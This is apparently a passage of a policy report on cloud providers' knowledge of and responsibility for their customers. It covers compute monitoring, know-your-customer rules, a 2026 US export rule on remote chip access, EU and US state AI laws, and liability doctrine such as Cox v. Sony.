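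Confidentiality is one obstacle, because a customer's usage can be a trade secret. In the US, constitutional limits on searches may also apply when the government is involved. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, argues that usage metrics may have less protection than encrypted content. It also argues that a provider that has no reason of its own to monitor customers might count as an agent of the government, which would make those limits apply.

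Competition law creates a different problem because the providers are rivals. Sharing records of who rents how many chips, and when, could help them guess each other's prices and spare capacity, and competition authorities are wary of such exchanges. An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting the records itself and sending providers only alerts about particular customers.

Providers also lack a common way to identify customers. One may know a company by its legal name, another by a subsidiary's name and a third by an employee's email address. They could instead use a shared code derived from each company's registration number. The independent body would have to produce the codes with a secret key, because registration numbers are often public and anyone who knew the method could otherwise work out which company each code belonged to.

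Even then, a customer that set up a separate shell company for each provider would have several codes. To link the codes, providers would need to know who ultimately owns each company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting ownership information in high-risk cases and screening it with specialised software, but warn that incomplete data can let sophisticated buyers through. As of June 2026, US providers had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

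### Work on systems that nobody monitors

A customer can use a well-monitored provider for ordinary work and do the risky part on its own machines. Ansari notes that cloud records don't cover those machines. The customer's account may then look safer, because the provider no longer receives the requests that would have raised flags.

For large training runs, governments can respond by tracking the chips. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that a seller cannot control where a chip goes after the first sale, whereas a cloud provider can keep checking its customers and cut off their access. Tracking would extend some oversight to chips that companies own, but people can evade it too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme put manufacturer's labels and serial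 numbers on non-working replica servers to hide from inspectors that the real ones had gone to China.

An automatic location check would be harder to fool with a replica, because the chip itself has to reply to a message from a trusted server. The server times the reply, and a fast one shows that the chip is nearby, since signals travel at a limited speed. An operator can still delay replies to obscure the chip's location, or use very fast connections to make it seem closer than it is.

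Tracking chips does much less to address small-scale misuse. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. He says that controlling such use through the chips would mean surveilling personal computers, which he rejects. Avellar and Grunewald write that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing.

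## What does the law require providers to find out about customers?

Adding up a customer's jobs or accounts requires knowing that they belong to the same customer. US banks have had to verify their customers' identities since 2003, but US cloud providers have no general duty to do so. Sanctions law forbids them to serve listed people and companies, so the large providers do check names. Since November 2026, a US export rule has also required chip suppliers and data centres outside the US to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power.

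### A model from banking

A US bank checks a new customer's identity, usually asks who owns or controls a company that opens an account, and reports suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Egan and Heim modeled their 2023 proposal on computing power on these duties. Providers would verify customers above a computing threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would be high enough to exempt most customers, and the government would adjust it as the technology changed.

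One argument for modeling cloud rules on banking rules is that the US has similar leverage over both industries. Fist points out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that the US government can track money around the world because so much of it moves in dollars, and that the US and a few allies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. A cloud provider can also treat customers in the same country differently, whereas a ban on chip exports to that country affects everyone there.

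The comparison with banks is weaker for spotting wrongdoing. A bank sees a payment's sender, recipient and amount, and unusual combinations can point to a crime. A company that rents out chips sees the customer and the amount, but not who receives the results.

### The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing, storage and networks. The rule would carry out instructions from two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers' use of American servers, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

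To carry out the 2021 order, providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) notes that resellers generally don't track who their customers are. Providers would have kept each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and phone number, and the network address, date and time of every login. They would also have had to ask American customers for proof, because they would have had no other way to establish who was foreign.

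The rule proposed to carry out the 2023 order would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, within 15 days of having "knowledge" of such a training run. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness that a run was highly probable, and that the government could infer this awareness if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out.

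The proposal did not make clear which models it covered. According to Fist, its only technical figure was "at least tens of billions of parameters" (weights), which a provider cannot count without examining the customer's model. Fist preferred a threshold based on computing power, because providers can estimate that from bills. He wrote that a customer with 20,000 linked H100s is probably not running an ordinary website.

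Commerce could also have ordered providers to cut off particular foreign customers, or a whole country, over a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and each order would have expired after a year unless Commerce extended it.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. CNAS found in June 2026 that US providers had no binding duty to verify customers.

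### The November 2026 rule on chips abroad

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to a company based in China, even if the chips are going to another country. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that the export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they weren't allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

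BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing. These companies are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. They include, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

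The threshold is 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, with a multiplication followed by an addition counting as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates the same number for the H100 and 223 for NVIDIA's newer B300.

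That is small by the standards of frontier AI. It would take 758 H100s about six months to perform 10²⁵ calculations at 40% of that 8-bit top speed. They would draw less than a megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule formally repeals, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

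The rule counts a customer's access across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data to each other, so a provider can't keep a customer under the threshold by placing 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS has not made clear whether access by unrelated companies at one data centre also counts together, so two Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each might be below the threshold or above it.

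### When a supplier is presumed to know

When a legal duty depends on knowledge, companies usually benefit from asking few questions. BIS has tried to prevent this in two ways. First, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. Second, BIS expects a chip supplier to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the matter before the sale.

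A data centre that has never asked who owns its customers may now find it hard to buy chips. This incentive is stronger than most of those in the 2024 proposal, because the supplier loses a sale if it can't get an answer. But the supplier needs answers about ownership and quantity, so a data centre could satisfy it completely without knowing what any customer runs.

The rule also covers some customers' customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS's introduction to the rule includes cases where a permitted customer trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. For example, the housing-advice firm behind the tenants' chatbot might rent 800 H100s from a data centre in Dublin and supply its model to a property company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The data centre might then need a licence, even if its contract is only with the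 housing-advice firm.

To find that out, the data centre has to ask the firm to say who buys its product. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to screen customers' owners, obtain statements about intended use, forbid resale to restricted companies, and write audit rights into contracts. A provider could learn a good deal about a customer's business from these measures without opening a file. But most of the information would come from the customer, and the provider would have little to check it against.

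The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably had the 12-million threshold in mind.

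BIS has also announced that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing remotely. It encourages companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable.

According to WilmerHale, it is also unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to computing that people use remotely. BIS had supported the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it, but it has not become law.

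### What the rule counts

The reasons BIS gives for the rule concern harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The threshold, however, depends only on who receives computing power and how much. Here is how the new control would apply to five invented customers, going by its wording:

| Customer and chips | Does the new control apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company; 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt for a week | Yes |
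| The same subsidiary; 700 H100s in Frankfurt for three years | No |
| The same subsidiary; 10,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because the chips have not left the US |
| Canadian company; 1,000 H100s in Toronto to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Canadian company; 10,000 H100s in Toronto for a fraud of its own | No |

The subsidiary would get about 110 times as much computing from the three-year rental as from the one-week rental, but only the one-week rental is above the threshold. This is because the threshold is set in TPP, which measures how fast the chips could work, not how much work they do over the rental. The longer rental might still need a licence under the older rule if the subsidiary was the data centre's main user.

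The Virginia case is the largest gap. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't reach chips in American data centres, as National Law Review points out. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of those data centres.

BIS does consider the type of work in one exception. A restricted company needs no licence for computing that it uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that this seems to contradict BIS's introduction, where BIS says that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exception would also be hard to police from hardware readings, because companies have to train recommender systems as well as run them. A classifier that detects training would therefore not show that a customer had switched to training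 a language model.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it can ask what an applicant intends to do. The new control requires no application for a customer below the threshold, or for one with no restricted owners or customers. Another part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion from those countries. Recipients that are based in the US or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

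An earlier rule, from January 2026, also focuses on identity. Under the Federal Register text (2026), companies can apply to sell certain chips to China if the recipient runs "rigorous" checks to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. If the recipient plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must give BIS a detailed list of the remote users, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

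### Cost, privacy and lost business

The industry first objected that the 2024 proposal covered too much. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition could include almost any online service into which people type information. The group also found little evidence that the checks would work. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, likewise asked the government in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) for clearer evidence of the threat and of how the rule would reduce it.

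BIS anticipated this objection, noting that similar requirements already exist in other industries. That shows companies can make such checks, but not that the checks would catch the customers of most concern. Fist supported the proposal but warned that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford false documents and shell companies. Identity checks are probably more effective against poorer or less careful customers, but they are expensive because providers must verify all of these customers.

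The new rule is narrower, but it still requires operators to work out how much computing they provide to each group of related companies across all their linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many existing contracts won't give them the right to the information they need. However, only operators with large numbers of advanced chips can cross the threshold, and they already count chips for billing. Working out which customers are related through ownership will therefore be harder than measuring the computing they use.

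The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but objected to its methods on privacy grounds. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that the US Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the government customers' phone numbers, email addresses and payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. It adds that storing login records for long periods may conflict with the GDPR. CDT asked Commerce to drop the compulsory reports, limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how the reports would comply with the Act.

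Commerce never published a final rule that answered these points. The 2026 rule avoids some of them because it mainly concerns companies and their owners, so operators have less reason to store a log of each person's visits. But it makes commercial secrecy a bigger problem, because a data centre now has to tell its chip supplier about its customer checks.

Fist raised a similar worry about the training reports. A French AI developer might not want an American cloud company that competes with it to record details of its models. He suggested that protected hardware could verify facts about a training run without revealing code or data. That might solve the problem for the size of a run, but the hardware can't be used to prove who ultimately owns the company renting it.

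ITIF also feared that foreign customers would see American clouds as an arm of the US government and go elsewhere, where they would be harder to watch. For that reason, Fist argued that where foreign clouds offer a good substitute, it may be better to keep the customer and the ability to observe it. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have had to weigh such drawbacks before cutting off any customer's access.

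Some of the loss of business under the 2026 rule is intended. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said every company in China would have less advanced computing to work with and that training Tencent's next models would probably take longer. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

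Lenders reacted within weeks. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's largest banks asked clients connected with data centres in Southeast Asia who was using their chips. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy NVIDIA chips for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии* reported both moves, citing Bloomberg. Banks can refuse to finance a data centre that doesn't know its customers.

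### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models rather than the sale of computing power. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, by which it means companies that develop such a model, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The main duties are to keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

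Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, track serious incidents, and report those incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

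A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to monitor their most capable models after release. The code's suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, and analysing logs and metadata in ways that protect privacy. Developers can find incidents by searching police and media reports and by making it easy for customers and others to report problems.

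Signatories have two days to file a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These European duties come closer to measuring downstream risk than the US export rule does, because developers have to look for harm as well as measure the amount of computing. But the duties cover only severe harms. If a tenant lost a deposit because of a forged letter from a landlord, for example, that probably wouldn't count as a serious incident.

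A company that only rents out chips is not a provider under the Act's definition, so it has none of these duties. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model under the developer's name would generally not be the model's provider either. Amazon has these duties for its own Nova models, but Anthropic has them for Claude, even when customers use Claude through Bedrock. As a result, one company can have the duty to track incidents while another holds most of the records.

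Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids governments from imposing a general duty on cloud storage and other hosting services to monitor what customers store. A hosting company must tell the authorities if it learns of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it doesn't have to search for it. Similarly, US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but explicitly does not require them to look for it.

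### State laws in the US

California nearly required know-your-customer checks in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, ask for the customer's business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

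Its successor, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires no such checks. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

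New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither New York nor California requires a company that only rents out chips to check its customers. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with no way to learn of harm outside its own systems may never have to file a report.

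## Who is responsible for harm that a provider did not see?

Under many liability rules, as under California's reporting deadline, a company's duties begin when it learns something. This gives providers a reason not to look. Suppose a yearly check of customers would cost a provider $1 million and prevent $5 million of losses to strangers. If the provider is liable only for harm it knows about, it saves $1 million by skipping the check and avoids the duties that any discovery would bring. If it were liable for all harm, known or not, it would pay for the check, but it would probably also turn away customers who merely looked risky.

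### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Suppose some end users of the tenants' chatbot use it to write fake letters from landlords. The provider that sells the model to the chatbot's owner has actual knowledge of this if it learns of it, for instance because a victim's lawyer sends proof and an employee confirms it. Courts often treat what an employee learns at work as known to the company, which could matter in a case like Microsoft's, where staff in one office may have known more than headquarters.

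Constructive knowledge is what a reasonably careful company in the same position would have known. If a fraud classifier has flagged 5,000 of a customer's end users, compared with about 20 at similar firms, and nobody at the provider has opened the alerts, a court could decide that the provider should have known. That conclusion is much harder to justify if the provider saw only that the customer's bill had tripled, because a bill can also triple when a university term starts.

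Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact one already strongly suspects, and courts treat it as equivalent to actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the company must believe the fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A provider would meet both conditions if its safety manager wrote that a customer's traffic was almost certainly fraudulent and a sales director then had the classifier turned off for that account.

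A general promise not to read content doesn't meet these conditions, because the provider made it to all its customers before it suspected any of them. A provider would find it harder to defend offering zero data retention to a customer it already suspects.

### Hosting protection in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act protects "hosting" services, which store information for customers. Allen & Overy's *Layer two providers of hosting services* lists cloud providers among them. A host isn't liable for a customer's illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it and acts quickly after gaining that knowledge. For damages claims, a host also loses this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

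According to the Act's introduction, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a complaint gives a provider knowledge of illegal content if it is precise and well supported enough for a careful company to identify that content. A general awareness that some customers store illegal material is not enough. The complaint "Your model writes fraudulent letters" would therefore be too general, but a copy of one letter with the account and time of the request might be enough.

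Under the Act, a host also doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith and with due care. It has to act on what it finds, so a provider that doesn't want to act still has a reason not to search. The Act bans general monitoring duties, so governments can't require providers to search everything they host, although courts and authorities can order a host to stop a specific violation.

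Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2026 narrowed the protection. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* explains that either knowledge of the content or control over it is enough to end the protection. In one case, Italy's communications regulator had fined Google over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. Google shared advertising revenue with the five creators involved, and in connection with that arrangement it had examined each channel's main theme, newest and most viewed videos, and metadata. The court held that this gave Google knowledge of the channels' essential content, so it could not claim the protection.

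Both rulings interpreted an older directive, but the DSA keeps the relevant wording. An AI provider that studies a customer's product before agreeing to share revenue might also risk losing its protection from liability, while one that scans for abuse in good faith should not. Many reviews serve both business and abuse detection, so a cautious lawyer might advise against them. But losing the protection doesn't make a provider liable, because the victim must still prove a claim under ordinary law.

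It is also doubtful whether hosting protection covers text a model writes. Bassini and Palumbo point out in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a host stores what its users supply, whereas a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt. The protection therefore fits a company that stores a customer's files better than one whose model wrote the fake letter. Bassini and Palumbo would still extend the DSA to generative AI, giving providers the protection in exchange for binding duties to manage risk.

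On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it can search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that ChatGPT's search function will need independent audits. The designation covers ChatGPT but not, for example, a housing-advice chatbot that another firm builds on OpenAI's API.

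### Cox v. Sony and the limits of knowledge in US law

US copyright law now takes a different approach. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), music companies wanted Cox, an internet provider, to pay for its subscribers' piracy. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a network address that someone had used to share copyrighted works.

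Cox sent warnings, suspended connections, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. The music companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a company is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority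 seems to have rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

This rule largely removes the legal risk of looking, since Cox could have studied every notice without becoming liable, but it also removes most of the legal reason to act on the notices. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the rule. She wrote that an internet provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admits that a competitor cut him off for years of piracy. She also argued that the rule makes pointless a 1998 law which protects internet providers from liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

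Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a company knew. She thought Cox knew too little for that, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, and some connections belonged to smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own. An AI provider that sells through a reseller is in much the same position. Under her approach, however, a provider that required customers to label their end users might be easier to sue, because it would know more about each end user.

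The law firm Knobbe Martens notes in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the decision may affect generative AI services. The ruling probably most helps companies that rent out chips, because chips have many lawful uses and the customer chooses the software. It helps model developers less, because if a model reproduces a protected song, the copyright owner can argue that the developer itself made the copy. The owner then doesn't need to prove that the developer intended to help anyone else infringe.

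*Cox* was a copyright case, so it also doesn't determine who is liable for a fake letter, which is fraud. The Supreme Court has required intent in some areas outside copyright too. In 2023 it rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by hosting the Islamic State's posts. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels, partly because the makers sold through distributors they did not control.

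But those cases concerned aiding and abetting. A tenant who paid a second deposit might sue for negligence, and the court would then ask whether the provider owed the tenant a duty of care and whether it took reasonable care. What the provider should have known could matter a great deal. Lawmakers and regulators can also set their own standards of knowledge, as the Commerce Department did in its new export rule. *Cox* is good evidence that US judges are reluctant to make companies police their customers without a statute, but lawmakers can still require them to.

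### Should customers answer for everything?

One view is that infrastructure should stay neutral and customers should answer for what they do with it. Electricity companies don't investigate what their customers plug in, and a company that can't see content will often punish the wrong people. The DSA's introduction takes a mild version of this view. It encourages victims to settle disputes, where possible, with whoever posted the content, and recommends sending removal orders to the company that can act against the specific item. If a cloud company can only close the whole account, stopping a few letters would cut off thousands of honest tenants.

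Neutrality is difficult to maintain in severe cases. In August 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, compared its security services to phone service, which phone companies don't cut off over what customers say. Days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, citing an immediate threat to human life. Making only customers responsible also leaves victims without recourse if the customer used a false identity and a stolen payment card. And model developers are not neutral in the way an electricity company is, because they train their models to refuse some requests.

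*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that responsibility should follow what each company controls. It describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see who else is in the supply chain. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how a model was made and how it is used, and often no single company knows both.

The three researchers think providers arrange this partly to their own advantage. In standard contracts, providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through the service but keep the right to change or withdraw it at will. EU data protection law takes a different approach. The Court of Justice has held that a company can be responsible for processing it influenced even if it never had access to the personal data. By analogy, a developer that decided how its model responds to requests for landlords' letters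 couldn't avoid all responsibility by saying it never read any of the letters.

This fits model APIs better than strict neutrality does, and it can still excuse a chip company that had little influence on the result. But Cobbe and colleagues deliberately offer no concrete scheme for dividing responsibility. They also acknowledge that customer checks and misuse monitoring would let a provider see only one or two steps further.

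### Should providers help to enforce the rules?

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that supply computing power. As securers, the companies would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic facts about who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether the work matches what customers declared. As enforcers, they would restrict customers who break the rules.

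Record keeping is the most useful of these for harm that nobody saw at the time, because the provider doesn't have to suspect anyone in advance. After an incident, investigators could use the records to find out who ran the system. The details could stay with the provider unless an investigation required them.

Enforcement is much less precise. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible but say a provider currently can't block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access until regulators have approved the work, and recommend an appeals process.

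The proposal by Heim and colleagues covers only customers that use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models, and it excludes ready-made models sold as a service. It was not meant to catch people who use a chatbot to commit fraud. Providers would also have a conflict of interest when checking AI companies they own or have invested in. Heim and colleagues warn that the provider and the AI company would then have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

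### Causing harm, contributing to it, or being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, but they offer a way to grade responsibility. They distinguish between a company that causes harm through its own activities, one that contributes to harm, and one that is only linked to harm through its products or a business relationship.

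In the example, the fraudster causes the tenant's loss. The firm behind the chatbot might contribute if it ignored complaints or advertised a tool for writing in a landlord's name. The provider would probably only be linked to the loss. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help repair the harm. One that is only linked to harm should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, but the principles don't require it to compensate the victim.

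A company's category can change over time. In 2017 the UN's human rights office advised that a bank linked to continuing harm could become a contributor if it knew about the harm and failed to take reasonable steps. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that received good evidence about the letters and renewed the firm's contract without asking questions.

Unlike knowledge-based liability, the principles call on companies to look for serious risks before they know of any harm, so a company that doesn't look has failed to meet them. Of these positions, this one best answers the dilemma, though "reasonable steps" is vague and nobody can sue under the principles directly. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes more specific criteria for governments that regulate providers. A provider's duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much it controls,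 what means it has, and how much influence it has over the customer.

### What a provider could fairly be held to

A provider that can't read content can't guarantee that its customers do no harm. A law could still require it to take certain steps, and hold it responsible for skipping them:

| Step | Main cost | What it misses | How an auditor could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about ownership, purpose and end users before signing | Delay and paperwork, hardest on small customers | False answers, later changes of purpose, stolen keys | Compare a sample of customer files with outside records |
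| Start with low usage limits and raise them after further checks | Slower growth for honest customers | Harm that needs little use; use split between accounts | Compare limits and approvals with usage records |
| Accept complaints from anyone | Staff time; false complaints, including from competitors | Victims who don't know which model was involved, or that one was | Send test complaints and time the response |
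| Investigate credible reports | Lawyers, technical experts, strained customer relations | Facts that appear only in the content | Review closed cases, including those where the provider did nothing |
| Require customers to monitor their end users and report serious harm | Work for customers; less privacy for end users | Dishonest or careless customers | Inspect the customer's procedures under audit rights in the contract |

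The first two steps should depend on how severe the harm could be as well as how much the customer uses the service. Questioning every hobbyist about their plans would be excessive, but a provider could reasonably question a small customer that wants looser limits on hacking-related work.

Investigating credible reports is probably the fairest of these duties, because it begins with evidence about a particular customer. Suppose a housing charity sends the provider 40 fake letters with nearly the same wording. The provider can't search for that wording if it has stored no text, but the firm behind the chatbot may have its own logs. The provider could give the firm ten days to search them, close the fraudsters' accounts and report what it found. If the firm refused without a good reason, the provider could lower its usage limit and eventually suspend it. Microsoft similarly asked Israel's defence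 ministry to show that it was complying with Microsoft's terms.

This works if the firm is honest. If the firm is running the fraud, it will report that it found nothing, and the provider will have to rely on the letters, its own records and what its employees know. An outside inspector whom both sides accept could read only the disputed conversations, if anyone has kept them. Under zero data retention, no copy exists unless the customer keeps one, so a provider could require customers in high-risk fields to keep logs for a short time. The provider would still keep its promise not to store content, but end users would have less privacy.

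A law could ensure that a provider doesn't become liable just because it ran a good-faith check, as the DSA does for hosts, while penalising one that skips a required check or ignores what it finds. In the example of the $1 million check, a provider would save money by running it if the expected penalty for skipping it were more than $1 million. The provider wouldn't have to pay for every loss that a competent check missed, so it would have less reason to reject unusual customers.

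Somebody independent would have to check that providers take these steps. A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who sees only the cases the provider opened won't learn about the complaints it ignored. Heim and colleagues suggest government spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for companies that supply computing power. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable because an order to stop investigating a profitable customer is unlikely to appear in the files an auditor receives.
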